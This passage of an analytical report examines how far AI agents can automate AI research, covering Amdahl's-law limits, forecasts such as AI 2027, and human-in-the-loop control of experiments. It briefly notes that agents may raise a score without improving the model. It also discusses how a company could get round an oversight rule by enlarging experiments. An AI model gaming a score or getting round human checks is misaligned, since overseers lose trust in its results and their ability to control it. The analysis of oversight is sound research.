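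OpenAI's records also give some idea of which work is moving to agents. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's categories. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance drop, and one team stopped holding them. Waiting for a colleague's help was part of the share of work that still needed people, and some of that waiting has apparently gone.

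High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. This is consistent with people keeping the decisions, but share of output is a poor measure of who makes them. A plan that redirects a month of work may take one page, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Owen's participants also spent little time choosing directions, so we would expect little text about planning even if agents were planning well.

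### When a score can replace a person's judgement

Two examples from 2026 suggest why people can step back from some research but not from other research. In March, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described spending months tuning the training setup for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and then leaving an agent to work on it alone for one night. The agent found fine adjustments he had missed, including some that affect one another, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. A systematic search can readily find such combinations, which a person could easily overlook.

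Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists, and that those at leading companies trust their intuition too much. In this project, the agent could try a change, check whether the score improved and choose the next change, so no one had to choose or judge each experiment. Karpathy's effort no longer grew with the number of experiments, as in Liang's model when the agent needs no help with new decisions.

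In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported a less successful attempt in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. No single score could replace the authors' judgement on these questions.

How much time the agents saved depends on how much of their rejected work the authors could reuse. If the authors could keep the code and redo only the analysis, the agents would have done the coding for them, and P4's cap of 2.5 would be a reasonable guide. If the authors had to start again because the agents had tested the wrong thing, the agents would have saved nothing, and the authors would have spent extra time reading the results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often either happens. The authors also had their own idea of how to answer each question,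 which might have made them judge the agents' work more harshly.

Karpathy doesn't expect the gains in easily measured work to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure. The overnight run had other advantages too. Small models train quickly, so an agent can try many changes in a night, and someone had already decided that GPT-2's score was worth improving. To find out whether the same changes help a model thousands of times larger, a company has to pay for a much bigger experiment, and it usually needs a person to decide whether that is worth the money.

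How much of the remaining work AI can take over therefore depends partly on how much research people can turn into problems with a score. A good test takes work to build, but agents can then use it many times. If a researcher spends 40 hours writing an evaluation that replaces half an hour of judgement per experiment, it has saved as much time as it took to write after 80 experiments. Running that many took a long time when a person needed a day to set up each one, but an agent that works all night can finish them much sooner. However, agents may find ways to raise the score without improving the model, and a person then has to notice.

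### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* and their critics disagreed about whether any human bottleneck would be left once AI became good enough. The forecast first estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or more compute. It then divided these times by the speedup it expected from AI. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* sets out the median estimates:

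| Milestone | What the AI can do | Research speedup | Human time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply | 5 | 3.4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human researcher's job, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research, vastly better than the best person | 250 | 95 years |
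| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person | 2,000 | |

If each speedup held until the next milestone, 117 years of human progress would take less than two years. Newman thought this estimate was "pricing to perfection". In his experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. AI research also involves many activities, and he expected it to gain new ones as models became more complex. Evaluating answers in law or business planning, for instance, may need experts from those fields. If AI was bad at judging such answers, he did not see how a company could quickly improve its models' answers, however fast everything else went.

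Greenblatt replied that the milestones already account for this. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher does better than people at any task that would otherwise hold up the research, so no such task is left. The AI would not need to be much better than people at every activity, because it could speed up an activity 30 times by doing it just as well as people but 30 times faster.

In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the objection for any AI that meets the definitions. Newman had taken "AI researcher" to mean only someone with that job title. But the broader definition also makes the milestones harder to reach. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, people must build it without having one to help them. The disagreement is then about how much human work each step needs, rather than how much AI speeds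 it up. If the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher needs 10 years of human work instead of 3.4, a fivefold speedup would shorten it to two years instead of about eight months.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expects AI's abilities to be fairly even across tasks by that stage. Coding tasks that take months are often vague, and it is hard to tell halfway through whether they are going well. An AI that can do them must have learned to work without constant feedback, which should help with other kinds of research too. On this view, the share of work that needs people might stay large for some time and then fall sharply, because the same abilities would let AI do most of what is left. Newman expects AI's abilities to be more uneven. An AI that succeeds at 80% of coding tasks could still be making slow progress on an important class of problems among the other 20%.

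Newman also suggested a way to test the forecast. If AI gives at least a modest speedup on a steadily wider range of tasks, bottlenecks are not holding back progress. If the speedups are large but limited to the same tasks, or if people have to supervise as much as before, the forecast is too optimistic. The evidence from 2026 on breadth favours the forecasters. Claude does large parts of more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, and OpenAI's agents are doing more in every category. The evidence on supervision is mixed, since Claude leads far more tasks than in February but OpenAI's agents still need frequent help with longer ones.

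Greenblatt's reply does not cover the period before AI reaches the milestones. No AI in 2026 met the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, so Amdahl's law can still limit research until one does. The forecast allowed for this by assuming a speedup factor of only 1.05 to 1.6 after AI had matched the best people on short research-engineering tests.

### Bottlenecks that fall one after another

Even a bottleneck that is hard to remove may be temporary. Anthropic called its bottleneck in human code review a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Companies can try to reduce such a bottleneck. For example, a software company that He and colleagues studied gave most of its reviews to AI.

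Automating a task speeds up research more once other tasks have been automated. In the illustrative 40-hour week, choosing experiments takes 4 hours, so automating it first would make the research 1.11 times faster. Once AI has made coding, analysis, meetings and writing instant, 12 hours remain, and choosing experiments takes a third of them. Automating it at that point would make the research 1.5 times faster, leaving only the 8 hours of waiting. OpenAI expects this pattern in its own work, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. It also expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks fade.

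So each remaining human task becomes more valuable to automate, which gives companies a reason to put more people and money into automating it. But these tasks may remain because they are the hardest to automate, and the extra investment may not succeed.

Experts disagree about which consideration will win. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the subject in July 2025 with people from leading AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. Newman and Greenblatt are both named on the resulting report. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works:

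| Picture | Work left to people | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Falls towards nothing, as faster research soon removes each bottleneck | Keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | Keeps falling | Levels off early, because research yields too little to drive further gains |
| Amdahl's law | Includes activities AI can't do, such as devising whole research programmes | Stays manageable |
| Expanding pie | Keeps gaining new kinds of task that AI can't yet do | May be very fast |

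"Fizzle" is a reminder that shrinking the share of work that needs people doesn't guarantee faster progress. AI could do nearly all the research while useful discoveries became so rare that capabilities hardly improved.

Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each group can explain away evidence against its view. For example, AI was bad at using a mouse and keyboard at the time. People who expected a plateau could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that someone would soon fix. Similarly, optimists about automation could point to the growing share of tasks that AI does. Sceptics could answer that those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so progress on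 them only means reaching the harder tasks sooner.

The rise in Anthropic's index from under 1% to 26% is consistent with both sides of this disagreement. If Claude continued to take the lead on another 25% of the work every six months, it would lead all of it by early 2028. But someone who thinks AI is taking the easy tasks first would expect the increase to slow well before then.

Even good data on human hours would not distinguish some of these scenarios for years. Suppose AI halves the existing human work every year, but research also gains new tasks that only people can do, equal to 5% of the original workload. Human work then falls from 50% of the original total to 30%, 20%, 15% and 12.5%, exactly as in the case where 10% of the work permanently needs a person. The cap on speedup approaches 10 in both cases, even though AI eventually learns every task in the first and never learns some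 tasks in the second.

To separate these cases, researchers need to know what people are doing as well as how long they spend on it. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether people keep having to take on new tasks that are hard to automate. They also suggest comparing how much compute companies give to experiments designed mainly by AI and to those designed mainly by people, which would show how far managers trust AI's research taste. They describe a ladder of capabilities that runs from engineering through conducting experiments to generating ideas and setting strategy. The time AI takes to climb the lower rungs might help predict when it will reach the top, but they knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs.

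Agents have already created new work for people, who have to instruct and check them. If agents become reliable enough, most of this work will disappear too. But if people have to keep finding new ways to check agents whose work they understand less and less, instructing and checking them could become the largest part of the work that still needs people.

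## Would keeping people in charge of every experiment hold progress back?

Companies usually treat the human share of research as something to reduce, but it could also be a safety measure. If AI models only gave advice, people would have to carry out and judge every experiment. Their working hours would limit how fast AI could help improve AI, which would give people more time to notice a dangerous development and respond.

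### AI that advises but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-autonomous model called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions with probabilities. The model would have no goals and keep no memory between questions.

They base their case for its safety on this lack of goals, not on slower research. They expect the model to help scientists "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", and one of the three uses they foresee is helping people build superintelligent AI more safely. The idea that human time would slow progress comes from Amdahl's law, and their proposal is best read as an example of a system where that idea might apply.

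In the proposed research cycle, Scientist AI starts with several theories that could explain the data, each with a probability. A second network proposes experiments, favouring those whose results should narrow down the theories most. The model screens out dangerous proposals, people perform or simulate the experiments, and the results go back into the data.

This is almost the reverse of how AI companies now divide the work, with agents doing much of the coding and people choosing what to test. P4 spends 60% of their time coding and running experiments, so if AI did everything else, the speedup would be capped at only 1.7 times. But an AI adviser can also write code on request, which leaves people with much less to do.

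It would be easy to take people out of the loop. Bengio and colleagues explain that feeding the model's answers and new observations back into its next question would turn it into an agent, which they want to avoid. In chemistry, someone or something would still have to handle the materials. In AI research, the experiments already run on computers, so a program could send each proposal to the chips and return the result without a person. Whether people stayed in charge would therefore depend more on company policy or law than on the model's design.

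### How many experiments can one person direct?

How much keeping people in charge slows progress depends on how much of their attention each experiment needs. In the illustrative budget below, an experiment originally takes 8 hours of a person's time: half an hour to choose it, 5.5 hours to write the code, 1.5 hours to start and watch the run, and half an hour to interpret the result.

| What the person does | Human hours per experiment | Experiments per 40-hour week | Speedup cap |
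|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Chooses, runs and interprets | 2.5 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Chooses and interprets | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| Chooses and interprets ten at a time, in one hour | 0.1 | 400 | 80 |

A company could describe any of these arrangements as keeping people in charge of every experiment, yet the caps range from 1 to 80. A non-autonomous model fits the second row best, because it can write code but someone else has to run it. Ordinary scheduling software could start the runs and bring the cap closer to 8, but a person would still have to handle crashes. Checking the advice also takes time, and if it added half an hour to the third row, the cap would fall from 8 to 5.3.

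Even a cap of 8 might not slow progress much compared with 2026. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 and algorithms supplying two thirds of progress, an eightfold researcher uplift would make overall AI progress 2.4 times as fast. That is more than the doubling METR found at Anthropic, which came mainly from AI assistance. On the same assumptions, progress would stay below double only if each experiment took at least 1.5 hours of human time. Under the 3.2-fold cap, progress could be about 1.6 times as fast.

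A company could also hire more people. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Twice as many researchers could direct twice as many experiments while giving each the same attention.

Coordination would reduce the benefit of agents. In Liang's example with 5,000 decisions, people have to fit their work together. If agents make each person ten times as productive, the best team size falls from 100 to 18, but elapsed time falls by less than half because each person produces more work for the others to integrate.

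A rule that requires only a person's approval would hold progress back even less, because people could spend less time on each experiment as the number of experiments grew. Reviewers did this at the software company that doubled its pull requests.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang offers a more general reason to expect human effort to keep up with the amount of work. His model divides a task into E decisions and gives the agent some prior knowledge of what the person wants. A decision is novel if the agent can't reliably predict the right answer from that knowledge. If ν is the share of novel decisions, total human effort is

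H = (ν + v + c + d) × E

Here v, c and d are the average effort per decision spent on checking output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. If none of them changes with task size, doubling the number of decisions doubles the effort. Liang calls this step "essentially bookkeeping", because the assumptions largely contain the result. The table gives the assumptions and what he thinks would happen without them.

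| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One broad instruction can settle many decisions, so people need to give fewer |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The boundary becomes less sharp, but effort still grows with the task |
| Checking requires a person to inspect the output | Automatic tests can do much of the checking |
| People know what they want at the start | In exploratory work, people also have to react to results |
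| The agent doesn't learn during the task | Effort may grow much more slowly than the task |

The last assumption matters most for long research projects, and Liang considers it the most likely reason his model would fail. Suppose the chance that a decision needs a person is 1 for the first decision, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A project with 1,000 decisions would need about 7.5 human judgements, and one with 10,000 would need about 9.8. Keeping a person available would hardly slow such a project, but requiring approval for every experiment would still slow it down.

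Liang also ran simulations with tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. For each decision, the program randomly chose whether it was novel and whether the agent made a mistake, then added the corresponding human effort. Effort grew almost exactly in proportion to task size for all four types of agent. This result was almost inevitable because the program adds the same average effort for every decision. Liang says that the simulations don't prove the model.

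They do illustrate how much human effort better agents could save. With 30% of decisions novel, the weaker agent required 0.84 units of human effort per decision and the stronger one 0.36, compared with 1 without AI. A perfect agent that needed no checking would still require 0.3, so the speedup is capped at about 3.3 times.

As evidence from real work, Liang cites METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers. He attributes the slowdown to tasks that were novel to the AI. That explanation fits his model, but he didn't measure how novel the tasks were, so the trial doesn't test it.

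Liang's calculation of how often people must check an agent is also weaker evidence than he suggests that human checks will keep slowing progress. If each step succeeds with probability p, a person who wants at least an 80% chance that everything since the last check is correct can wait about ln(0.8)/ln(p) steps between checks. That means checking every 4 steps at 95% reliability, every 22 at 99% and every 223 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore cuts the number of checks about tenfold, although Liang says that the frequency of checks falls only logarithmically as agents improve. Human effort would still grow with the size of the task, but it could become too small to delay research.

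Liang expects that when AI improves itself, inventing new architectures and training methods will consist almost entirely of novel decisions. Each insight depends on earlier ones, so he thinks running more copies of an AI wouldn't help. But he accepts that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of such insights into a few days. The need to reach insights in order therefore slows research to human speed only if people have to supply the judgement.

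Even then, human control of experiments would do little to prevent the misuse of existing knowledge. Liang warns that AI could become very effective at using what people already know, including known methods of cyberattack, while remaining mediocre at discovering anything new.

### When advice makes each experiment more valuable

Amdahl's law describes the speedup from saving time, not any improvement in the experiments themselves. In the illustrative budget, suppose one experiment in ten succeeds. Five experiments a week then produce an average of 0.5 successes. If AI cuts the human time to an hour per experiment and its advice doubles the success rate to 20%, 40 experiments a week produce an average of 8. Successes rise 16-fold, although the number of experiments rises only eightfold and each still takes an hour of human time.

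A rule about human hours can't limit the gain from raising the success rate of experiments, but a success rate of 10% can rise at most tenfold. A high success rate can also be a bad sign, because researchers learn nothing from an experiment that is certain to work.

Bengio and colleagues use information gain, which avoids that problem by also counting failures that rule out a theory. A reliable yes-or-no test gives an average of 0.47 bits of information when the chance of success is 10%, and 1 bit, the maximum, when the odds are even. Better choices could therefore make such tests about 2.1 times as informative, close to the doubling in the example. Larger gains would have to come from asking more important questions or designing experiments with more than two possible results.

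But AI may be worst at choosing well. Cunningham and colleagues think that agents could make steady progress on benchmarks but remain weaker at major breakthroughs and at developing "vision" or "taste". They cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas favorably compared with people's, and another that found AI weak in both taste and execution when it attempted research by itself.

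They also report an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude and human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made better decisions than the researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This weakens the claim that AI has no research taste, but a win rate doesn't show how much the better decisions were worth.

Poor taste does less harm in an adviser than in an agent. A researcher who recognises a bad suggestion loses only the time it took to read, whereas an agent might use a week of computing power on it. Researchers who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones lose this protection. But even at half the original success rate, 40 experiments would produce four times as many successes as the original five. The success rate would have to fall to an eighth of its original level to cancel out the eightfold increase in experiments.

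### How strong must the feedback be?

These caps apply at a single point in time, but faster research produces better models, which can make research faster again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

Their estimate follows one cycle of the loop. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

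They compare this threshold with the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave no uplift at the start of that range and a fourfold uplift by the end, the figure Anthropic staff reported for Mythos Preview, then research productivity rose by about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

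Naam, whose chart of the loop's strength links to the same model, thinks the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of that difference could come from the uplift used in the calculation, as the next table shows. The last column applies Greenblatt's exponent because faster staff speed up only part of research.

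| Researcher uplift over the 16 points | Times stronger the loop must be | With a labour exponent of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 (METR's survey, highest value answer) | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| 1.4 (METR's survey, lowest value answer) | 7.3 | 13 |

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that research output should rise by less than staff productivity. By their reasoning, the gap is probably larger than their headline numbers indicate, and Naam's range looks reasonable.

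Faster algorithmic progress would narrow the gap. By one estimate, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would then fall from 15% to about 7% per point, which a fourfold uplift would pass but a twofold uplift would not.

Both analyses appeared in September 2026, before METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That finding doesn't show that the loop had become self-sustaining, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing too. The staff polls are more suggestive, because reported uplift tripled between March and October. If that tripling was real, the loop would be above the threshold as long as the models gained fewer than about seven index points in that time, or about four with the labour exponent. The polls are too weak to settle whether the loop crossed the threshold,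 but they show how quickly an estimate based on a fourfold uplift could become outdated.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only one of two algorithms that a model needs. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the parts:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Amdahl's law applies to compute as well as working time. If two parts of a process start out using equal amounts of compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency. Progress may accelerate while AI improves the easier part, but it then stalls unless AI can also improve the other.

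Human control of experiments would also leave some of the feedback in AI development unaffected. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. That loop can strengthen even if people take as long as before to make each research decision.

### A human share that shrinks but never disappears

The loop could sustain itself even if AI never takes over all of research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI models research as many complementary tasks, some of which always need people. Tadepalli defines "capability" as the share of tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" as how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

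However much computing power the company has, people's remaining tasks limit research output to

L × (1 / human share)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of researchers and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This is the cap from Kwa's model of coding, applied to research as a whole. Halving the human share doubles the limit under Amdahl's law but raises it almost sixfold at Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61. The human share never reaches zero, but the limit can still rise forever.

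For growth to feed on itself, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both this limit and AI's efficiency. If efficiency grew more slowly, the company would have too little AI labour to use the higher limit. Tadepalli measures each condition by a "return", which must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so the efficiency condition only just holds.

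The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none that are longer. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Excluding the part of the trend due to more computing power, his figures imply that the human share shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

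Even at σ = 0, the capability return would be about 1.35, so strict Amdahl's law wouldn't prevent self-sustaining growth as long as the human share kept falling this fast. But task length is a doubtful guide to which work people will keep. Owen's participants spent little time choosing a research direction, yet they considered it hard to automate. In this model, AI would take over that task early because it is short.

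Tadepalli simulated 200,000 cases with varied inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7% and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. The model also leaves out limits on experiment compute, which could prevent an explosion. It treats superhuman research taste only as an efficiency gain, so it could fail to show an explosion that would occur. The analysis is dated 27 October, so it also came before METR's November findings.

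A permanent rule that people must choose and interpret experiments would change the result, because the human share could not keep shrinking. In the illustrative budget, the share would stop shrinking at 1 hour in 8, or 12.5%. Tadepalli doesn't analyse such a rule, but in his model any permanent human share eventually ends the acceleration. Research output would be limited to 8 times its original level at σ = 0, 64 times at σ = 0.5 and about 207 times at σ = 0.61. At the higher elasticities, the acceleration might end only after enormous progress.

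The elasticity, σ, would depend on how the rule was worded. If every experiment needed an hour of a person's time, and experiments stayed the same size, a company couldn't replace human judgement with more AI work, so σ would be close to 0. But the company could get around this by making experiments larger. If it counted a comparison of 100 training methods as one experiment, a single human decision would cover 100 times as much work. An effective rule would therefore have to limit how much AI work a person can authorise with one decision.

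Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress should look first at efficiency. At his central estimates, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion, whereas the capability return would have to fall by about 71%. Slowing the transfer of tasks to AI might therefore achieve little unless people kept some essential tasks permanently.

### What full automation would change

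Research at Forethought has often assumed instead that AI already does all the research. People then no longer limit output, but useful ideas may still get harder to find. Growth sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles the efficiency of the software. Tadepalli lists two Forethought estimates of how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research. One ranges from 1 to 4, and the other has a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Removing people from research would therefore make explosive growth possible but would not guarantee it.

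In the most extreme scenarios, capabilities approach infinity by a fixed date. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), this can happen only if the time needed to go around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without approaching infinity by a fixed date.

The paper's condition suggests another way people could limit progress. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to produce its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to 24 months, so infinitely many generations would fit into two years. If people needed a month to evaluate each generation before it could start work on the next, the first three steps would take 13, 7 and 4 months, so only three new generations would fit. Later steps would shrink towards one month but never reach it. A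 month of human evaluation would therefore rule out infinitely many generations in a finite time, but it would eventually allow almost 12 a year.
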